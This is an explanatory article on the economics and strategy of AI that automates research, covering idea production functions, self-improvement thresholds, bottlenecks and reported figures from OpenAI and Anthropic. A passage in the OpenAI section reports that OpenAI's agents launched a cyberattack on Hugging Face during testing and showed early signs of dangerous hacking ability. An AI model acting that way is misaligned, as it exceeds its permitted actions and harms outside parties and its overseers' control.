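# Economic and strategic effects of AI that automates invention and research

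## What a general-purpose inventing system is and why it could change investment and competition

A general-purpose inventing system is a machine that could produce new inventions in any field, from medicines to mathematics, and could also improve its own design. No complete version exists, but artificial intelligence (AI) already does parts of the work, and several AI companies, their investors and some governments spend and compete on the expectation that it will do the rest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that leading AI companies aim to automate their own research while committing more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined.

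The belief behind this spending, called the invention claim here, is that AI's greatest value lies in producing new inventions, whatever the field. The claim has a technical part (AI can do this), an economic part (the gains are large) and a strategic part (a lead in it grows). One part can be true without the others. For example, an AI system might invent a great deal but earn its owner little, or it might earn a fortune while rivals remain only a few months behind. Economists developed most of the ideas needed to separate these questions long before the current AI boom, largely by studying seeds, engines and computer chips.

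### From the ultraintelligent machine to deep learning

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

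Good's argument leaves out how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to design. If each improvement is harder than the last, progress can become very slow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that even AI that fully automates AI research need not set off an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or a slow step holds up the process.

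In a 1957 study of hybrid corn, the economist Zvi Griliches called double-cross hybridization, the breeding technique behind it, "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to make new varieties for one locality after another. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) apply the phrase to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They compare deep learning to the optical lens, which was useful in spectacles but mattered far more in microscopes and telescopes, which opened whole fields of inquiry.

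A tool can change research in one field and be useless in another. The genetically engineered laboratory mouse, for example, transformed biomedical research but has no obvious use in aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues therefore asked whether deep learning is a general-purpose technology separately from whether it is a method of invention. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads across many sectors, prompts further inventions in them and keeps improving. The researchers classed industrial robots as neither, self-driving vehicles as only a general-purpose technology, and software for reading brain scans as only a method of invention. They argued that deep learning could be both. In their counts of papers and patents from 1990 to 2015, work on learning methods shifted quickly toward applications after 2009, which supports the claim that deep learning is general-purpose but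 does not show that anyone was inventing faster.

In *Generative AI at the crossroads*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Baily and colleagues sort technologies into three types by their effect on productivity growth. Some, like the light bulb, raise growth while people are adopting them. Once everyone has them, output per hour stays higher but growth returns to its old rate. General-purpose technologies, like the dynamo, raise growth for longer because they keep improving, and each improvement leads to new products and new ways of organizing work. Inventions of a method of invention, like the microscope, make research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but they caution that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

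### How research effort turns into technology

How much growth does a microscope buy? Economists approach this with an idea production function, a formula that relates the growth of technology to research effort and to the level of technology already reached:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha \, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital). The left-hand side is its growth rate, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the standard nicknames for the two exponents. λ captures "stepping on toes", where researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth at that moment, and at lower values growth less than doubles because of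 this duplication. β captures "fishing out", where researchers find the easy ideas first. A higher β means that each further percent of progress takes more effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known measurements of research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort. It estimates the effective number of US researchers by dividing investment in research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated workers. That number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had, if anything, fallen. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Narrower fields showed the same pattern. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity for crop yields was falling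 by about 5 percent a year. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results alongside complementary work and mostly agrees.

Bloom and colleagues estimated β for the US economy at 3.4 in their 2017 draft and at 3.1 in the article they published in 2020, with λ set to 1. If research effort grows at its historical average of 4.3 percent a year, a β of 3.1 implies that technology grows by 4.3/3.1, or about 1.4 percent a year. If effort doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4.3 percent, technology growth immediately doubles to 2.8 percent. Because technology is then advancing faster and each advance makes the next one harder, growth falls back toward 1.4 percent. The level of technology remains higher, at 2^(1/3.1), or about 1.25 times what it would otherwise have been. A tenfold jump in effort raises the level to 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1 times.

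| Years after the jump | Growth, effort doubled | Lead over old path | Growth, effort up tenfold | Lead over old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% | 13.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 10% | 3.3% | 58% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 19% | 1.8% | 92% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 23% | 1.5% | 103% |
| Long run | 1.4% | 25% | 1.4% | 110% |

A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles α, which has the same effect in the formula as doubling S. On these numbers, a microscope that arrives once and never improves therefore has the same kind of effect as a very good light bulb. It raises the level of technology by a quarter over decades. For technology to keep growing faster, research effort must also keep growing faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century's worth of progress in ten years would take a more than 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade, or roughly a doubling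 every year. No country could train people at that rate, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply the effort.

The estimate β = 3.1 is uncertain, but the long-run result depends only on the ratio λ/β, here about 0.32. That ratio barely changes if λ is three-quarters, because the estimate of β then falls to 2.4. However, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the statistical methods, argues that nothing in Bloom and colleagues' paper or data shows that λ is well above zero, so that assumption needs other evidence. Bloom and colleagues also name other possible explanations for the decline, such as companies doing more research merely to defend their market position, or a fall in basic research. If those are the cause, the remaining ideas are easier to find than the formula implies, and extra research effort would produce more.

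### When better technology supplies more researchers

So far research effort has come from outside the formula: universities trained people and companies hired them. Good's argument needs something else, a technology that is itself a supply of researchers. Take the extreme case in which AI does all the research and S rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the formula leaves

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c \, A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

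with c a constant. If λ/β is greater than 1, growth speeds up as technology improves, because each advance adds more research effort than the next advance requires. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows down. At exactly 1 it holds steady.

With the economy-wide figures, the loop fades quickly, because each doubling of technology would cut the growth rate to less than a quarter of its previous level (2^(−2.1), or 0.23). This result assumes that research effort grows in strict proportion to technology. If doubling technology instead quadrupled research effort, because the AI researchers became better as well as more numerous, a ratio of one half would be enough to sustain the loop.

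The exponents also vary widely between fields. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found a β of only 0.2, so with λ = 1 the ratio λ/β is 5. Yet chip progress stayed steady for nearly half a century. Better chips gave designers better tools but did not increase the number of designers, so the feedback loop was never complete. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be the first field where it is, since a better model can start working on its successor almost immediately.

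The reported central estimates of λ/β for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. With the averaged exponents (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality would multiply the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76 percent as long. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress.

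The 90 percent intervals are wide, and in two of the three subfields they reach below 1. The historical data come from years in which labs were also buying far more compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute. That would make the true ratio lower. The estimates also leave out most improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise the ratio. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same formula and ratio, and also stresses that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get.

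Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is already strong enough to accelerate by itself, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1. The first, the return to research effort, is about 1, since the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on them have each been roughly tripling every year. The second, the response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms, is about 6.5. The third is the boost that more capable AI gives to research. For the product to exceed 1, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability, must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5). They estimate that it has raised productivity by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks over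 many steps). The product is therefore about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the loop is getting stronger. The 9 percent estimate is based on engineers' reports of their own speed, and the researchers call their calculation "rough back-of-the-envelope."

They also raise the possibility that models could improve quickly at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can score each attempt, but gain much less in the abilities that the rest of the economy would pay for. This could happen because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI. The technical part of the invention claim would then hold in one field, but the economic part would remain uncertain.

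### Steps that stay slow

A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process because nobody has sped it up. Suppose AI cannot speed up a tenth of the work in a project. If it does the other nine-tenths ten times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, so it runs about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that nine-tenths a hundred times as fast, the project takes 0.109 of its original time and runs about 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would still take as long as before.

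The slow tenth's share of the schedule also grows, from 10 percent at the start to over half once the rest runs ten times faster. After that, a better laboratory or a quicker trial may be worth more than a better model.

The slow tenth varies by field. In AI research, Chan and colleagues point to training runs, which can last three months or more, and to the compute that experiments use. Drug developers have to wait for human trials. Some delays are purely administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key US meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice. Many of these steps verify whether a proposed result is true or works, so Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

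This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the experiments must still be done, which is sometimes false. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which biologists would otherwise have had to work out by experiment. For many purposes, its predictions made those experiments unnecessary, although researchers still need the laboratory to learn how a protein behaves with a drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue more broadly that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could raise it even if particle physics stood still. That argument holds for the total number of discoveries, but a patient waiting for a particular medicine needs progress on that medicine.

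Automation might also change which ideas researchers pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that invent by combining existing ideas, which AI makes easier. In the model, competition then pushes firms to combine more closely related ideas, and knowledge grows more slowly once the share of automated tasks passes a certain point. This result comes from a simulation and has no empirical support yet, but it describes a limit on knowledge growth that faster machines would not remove.

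### What an investor, a lab and a state each have at stake

An investor's return on an inventing system depends on appropriability, the share of an invention's value that the inventor keeps and does not lose to imitators and customers. Makers of research tools tend to keep little of the value. Cockburn and colleagues, drawing on the economist Suzanne Scotchmer, explain that the value appears several steps later, in products that nobody could have named when the toolmaker was negotiating a price. Giving the toolmaker strong patents can make things worse by deterring later inventors, who would face hold-up by the toolmaker. Some of the benefit also goes to people who sign no contract, such as the next generation of inventors, who learn from the work for free.

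Economists call these leaks spillovers. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* describes a common way to measure them, which is to test whether one firm's productivity rises with the research spending of others. AI's spillovers appear large so far. Cunningham and colleagues think the revenue of AI firms is probably only a small share of the value they create, and cite experiments in which people wanted far more money to give up chatbots than the companies earn from them. This benefits users, but it means that shareholders could make a poor investment even if the economic part of the invention claim is entirely right. The owner could try to capture more of the value by keeping the system in-house and selling the medicines or chip designs it produces, but would then also have to pay for the trials and factories, where the bottlenecks are.

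A lab cares more about being first. In 2019 Cockburn and colleagues attributed the first-mover advantage to data. The algorithms were public, but a company that gathered the best data in some application early on might keep its lead for a long time. They warned that firms would race to duplicate each other's collections and then refuse to share them, though they also noted that plenty of new firms were still entering. Self-improving research would give a different sort of advantage, which the formula from the previous pages describes. Suppose two labs each run their own loop without copying each other, and each grows at the rate c·A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the lab with the higher A grows faster and the gap widens. With the exponents Chan and colleagues use, a lab with twice its rival's software quality would improve 1.31 times as fast. If λ is smaller than β, the follower grows faster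 and the lead shrinks even without copying. The strategic part of the claim therefore depends on the same ratio as Good's explosion, and also on followers being unable to simply copy the leader.

Competitors can currently copy much of what the leading labs develop. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Competitors can also save compute by waiting. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a company that waited two years would need about a ninth as much. Few frontier labs can wait, because most of their research funding depends on investors' expectations rather than revenue, and a lab that announced a plan to come second would have trouble raising money.

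The calculation is different again for a state. Its citizens can benefit from a cheaper medicine even if the state captures none of the returns, and it hardly matters to them which country invented it. On that view, spillovers are a reason to let other countries pay first. Military uses create the opposite incentive, because a state's security depends on how its capabilities compare with its rivals'. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresaw this might act or threaten to act first. They allow that the spread of technology could help keep power in check. How much it helps depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of the lag. A follower four months behind is close today, but if AI progress sped up tenfold and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would equal more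 than three years of progress at today's pace.

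## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher, a system that could carry out larger AI research projects on its own, by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company might fail completely. He also put OpenAI's compute commitments at about 30 gigawatts of data-center capacity, with a total cost of about $1.4 trillion, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. Thirty gigawatts is roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors.

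OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first deadline. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this test and judged the result itself. The phrase "under human direction" also allows for a lot of human intervention. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention.

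OpenAI's spending plans have changed more than its research goals. In November 2025 Altman said the $1.4 trillion would be spent over about eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The cut is smaller than it looks because the two totals cover different periods. Spread evenly, the first plan would come to $175 billion a year and the second, over five years, to $120 billion a year. The plans may be closer still if spending was always meant to start low and rise. Only part of this money is for automated research, because the same data centers also run ChatGPT for paying customers.

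### Why a lab would start with its own research

A lab that wants to automate invention has practical reasons to start with AI research. Nearly all of the work happens on computers, so an agent does not need a physical laboratory, and the lab's own employees can judge the results. Toolmakers usually struggle to capture the value of what others invent with their tools. The lab largely avoids this problem because it is the first user of its own tool and can put any improvement straight into a model it sells. Most importantly, AI research is the field in which each model could help build a better one.

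OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, and it argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on defenses against dangerous AI. It also says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that these benefits do not necessarily justify pursuing rapid self-improvement. So far, people account for much of the growth in its safety work. OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, which the company linked to new hires, staff moving from other work and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

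AI researchers think of an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, watch the training run for bugs and misbehavior, and merge the ideas that worked into the next large model. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. An agent that is excellent at only three of the five steps may therefore speed up the loop very little.

### What OpenAI measured

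On November 18, OpenAI updated the September figures in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Its main numbers are in two news accounts, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
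|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (October) |
| Daily AI use, median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Daily AI use, 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Unaided success, two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Unaided success, four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

The first row measures running time. OpenAI added up the hours that agents ran across its research organization, converted them into eight-hour days and compared the total with human workdays. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, including time from subagents that other agents launched. An agent that makes no progress for six hours adds as much to this total as one that spends six hours fixing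 a serious bug. The October figure is an average per researcher, so it may not be strictly comparable with August's. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

The dollar figures value the same activity at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, not at its own cost. The median roughly quadrupled in two months, and October's figure was 62 percent above September's. OpenAI says the rise could reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. A researcher who switched to a model at twice the price and used it in the same way would double the figure without doing more research.

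OpenAI also counted experiments, and in August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Experiment counts are a closer measure of research than running time, but OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over the period, and researchers with more compute can run more experiments with or without agents. The November report lists experiments and changed lines of code under "outputs", but a lab can run many more experiments and learn only a little more from them.

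The success rates are the most informative numbers in either report, and the hardest to produce. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. OpenAI updated the method for the comparison between March and October, and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated between those months. If researchers had learned which tasks the agents couldn't do and stopped assigning them, the success rate would have gone up even with the same model.

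The agents' success also varied widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded without help in an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. To see where researchers were using agents, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Use grew in every category between January and August. Writing code dominated in January, and technical help and monitoring grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output.

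Agents seem to have removed at least one bottleneck in OpenAI's research. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that researchers took these questions to instead.

There is less evidence about the quality of agents' ideas. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a small sample of recollections, but if they are accurate, agents had begun to contribute to generating ideas, the step that people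 expected to keep longest. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at it.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Popular AI (2026) argues in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 figure does not mean research is going three times as fast, because running time measures neither discoveries nor improvements to models. The success rates do not translate directly into speed either.

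For example, a researcher might have a task that would take three hours by hand. Giving an agent the instructions and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher loses that half hour and still has to do the task by hand. At March's success rate of 23 percent, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or about 2.8 hours. At October's 46 percent, it is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. Doubling the success rate therefore raised the researcher's speed from 1.07 to 1.42 times that of working by hand.

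In a ten-week project, a researcher might spend a week and a half choosing the problem and working out what the results mean, five weeks on tasks like the one above, and three and a half weeks waiting for compute. Automating those tasks would shorten only the five weeks spent on them.

| Agents' success rate | Expected time for a three-hour task | Length of project | Speed-up of project | Projects per researcher, if compute is plentiful |
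|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 3.0 hours | 10.0 weeks | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 23% (March) | 2.8 hours | 9.7 weeks | 1.03× | 1.05× |
| 46% (October) | 2.1 hours | 8.5 weeks | 1.17× | 1.29× |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 5.8 weeks | 1.71× | 2.79× |

Only the success rates for March and October come from OpenAI, and everything else is an assumption. On these assumptions, the project runs about 13 percent faster in October than in March, although agents succeed twice as often. Even agents that never failed would not double the project's speed.

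The last column allows for a researcher who starts a second project while the first one waits for compute. Many people at OpenAI now seem to work this way. According to The Rundown AI, over two-thirds of its researchers have four or more agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Parallel work helps a good deal, but every extra project needs its own experiments. For each researcher to complete 2.79 times as many projects, the lab would need 2.79 times as much compute, or the extra projects would have to wait.

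The example is crude in other ways. A failed attempt may still produce something useful, and agents can do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, both of which would make the true gain larger. Mistakes that nobody notices until much later would make it smaller.

Another estimate of the gain comes from a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that would do equally well with everyone and no agents, or with agents and 60 percent of its people, gets 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much from each person when it has agents. The multiple would be lower if people duplicate each other's work or compute limits the team, because losing 40 percent of the people would then reduce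 output by less than 40 percent. The answers are guesses, but they are about usefulness, which running time does not measure. They also suggest that compute was the scarcer resource, since respondents were willing to give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their compute.

OpenAI's response to an accident in the summer also suggests that compute, more than code, was in short supply. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's agents launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra further after seeing early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week,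 the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that total allocation fell by only about 2 percent, so researchers evidently had plenty of other work ready to run when chips became available.

### A measure of the models themselves

If agents are speeding up AI research, the models should be improving faster. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data that could help show whether they are. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal for shared limits on AI capabilities.

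Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

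$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model that gave the right token a probability of 50 percent in one place and 80 percent in another would have losses of 0.69 and 0.22, which average 0.46. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, here 1.58. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.58 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's charts show the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss.

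*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes losses for 13 models, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to this OpenAI data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times.

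The typical (geometric average) probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year at the old rate, and rises by about 17 percent a year at the new one. By METR's trend lines, OpenAI has been making as much progress in six months as it used to make in three and a half years.

The bend is more surprising than it would be for most measures, because the loss normally gets harder to reduce. Researchers usually describe it with a scaling law, L = E + kC^(−a), where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and k and a are constants. Suppose the removable part is 0.5 and a is 0.05. The first tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by 0.054, the next by 0.048 and the one after by 0.043. If compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes, the curve should flatten. OpenAI must have added compute faster, used it better,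 or changed the data or the measurement for the curve to turn sharply downward.

### What else could have bent the curve

AI agents are one possible cause of the acceleration, but the timing doesn't fit its beginning well. The acceleration began in February, and the first models after that must have relied on research done well before then. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, and total agent runtime did not exceed human labor until June. Agents could have contributed more to the later models, as OpenAI's researchers say Codex did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

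gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with the extra compute it had been unable to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation but reasonably thinks it should be the null hypothesis.

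The data before the bend support this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Some of the 2026 improvement therefore only returned OpenAI's models to a level the company had already reached. The flat stretch also makes the acceleration look larger. If the loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before the bend, the same slope in 2026 would count as a threefold acceleration instead of a sevenfold one. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, and its decline also seems to have sped up that year, but less clearly.

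More compute may account for much of the rest. OpenAI's chart plots the loss against each model's date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell a better method from a bigger training run. The distinction matters here because a lab can lower its loss by raising money for more chips, without discovering anything new.

Better data is another candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while newer model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by frontier standards, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI. But OpenAI measures its loss on code, and a training mix with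 more or better code could lower that loss without making the model much better at anything else.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI may not have corrected the published figures for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the later bend look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the test set is small, as OpenAI admits.

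Even if the bend is real, it may not mean that the finished models are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. For example, GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. So for most of 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss barely changed.

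In 2026 the mismatch is reversed, with no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own composite index to match the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers published on December 5. Models differ in how much their results improve when they write out more steps, and gains in that skill can raise test scores even when the loss stays flat. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in this way and its recent ones mainly through pretraining, the indexes could rise steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI has found a second source of progress, but its models' overall abilities have not yet sped up to match.

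## Anthropic's use of AI to build AI, and the proposals to slow it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its automated research in June 2026, three months before OpenAI announced its research intern. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By November 2026 the company had delayed training its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing a law to limit how quickly AI can improve AI.

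### What Claude does at Anthropic

The 80 percent figure measures who writes the code, not how much more the company gets done. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. More code also takes longer to review. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight hours a day. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested that reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

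Staff estimated a smaller gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, so it left out jobs they took on because they took little effort with Claude. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise, so it probably valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's salary.

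Anthropic tests every model it releases on how much it can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that Anthropic's real training runs would go 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all start from the same code.

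Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score is the share recovered of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent and designed every experiment themselves. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 points, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

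The agents worked for 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, but the compute cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that agents that can run many experiments against a single score will find methods that suit that particular setup. If so, a lab would still need people, or much larger experiments, to find out which of the agents' discoveries are worth keeping.

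Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour and could have made a better choice. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the human had made a strong move, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

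These rates give a rough idea of how much Claude's judgment has to improve. If a researcher's choice is weak in a fraction x of cases, Claude's choice is better in 0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) of all cases, which exceeds one half only when x is above 0.68. A lab that let Claude make every such decision would therefore do better only if its researchers made weak choices more than two-thirds of the time.

Anthropic doubts that this gap will hold AI research back for long. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. This argument supports the technical part of the invention claim in AI research, most strongly for tasks with a clear score, but it doesn't show how much faster the whole process becomes. The company says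 it has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

### Two labs and a lead that grows

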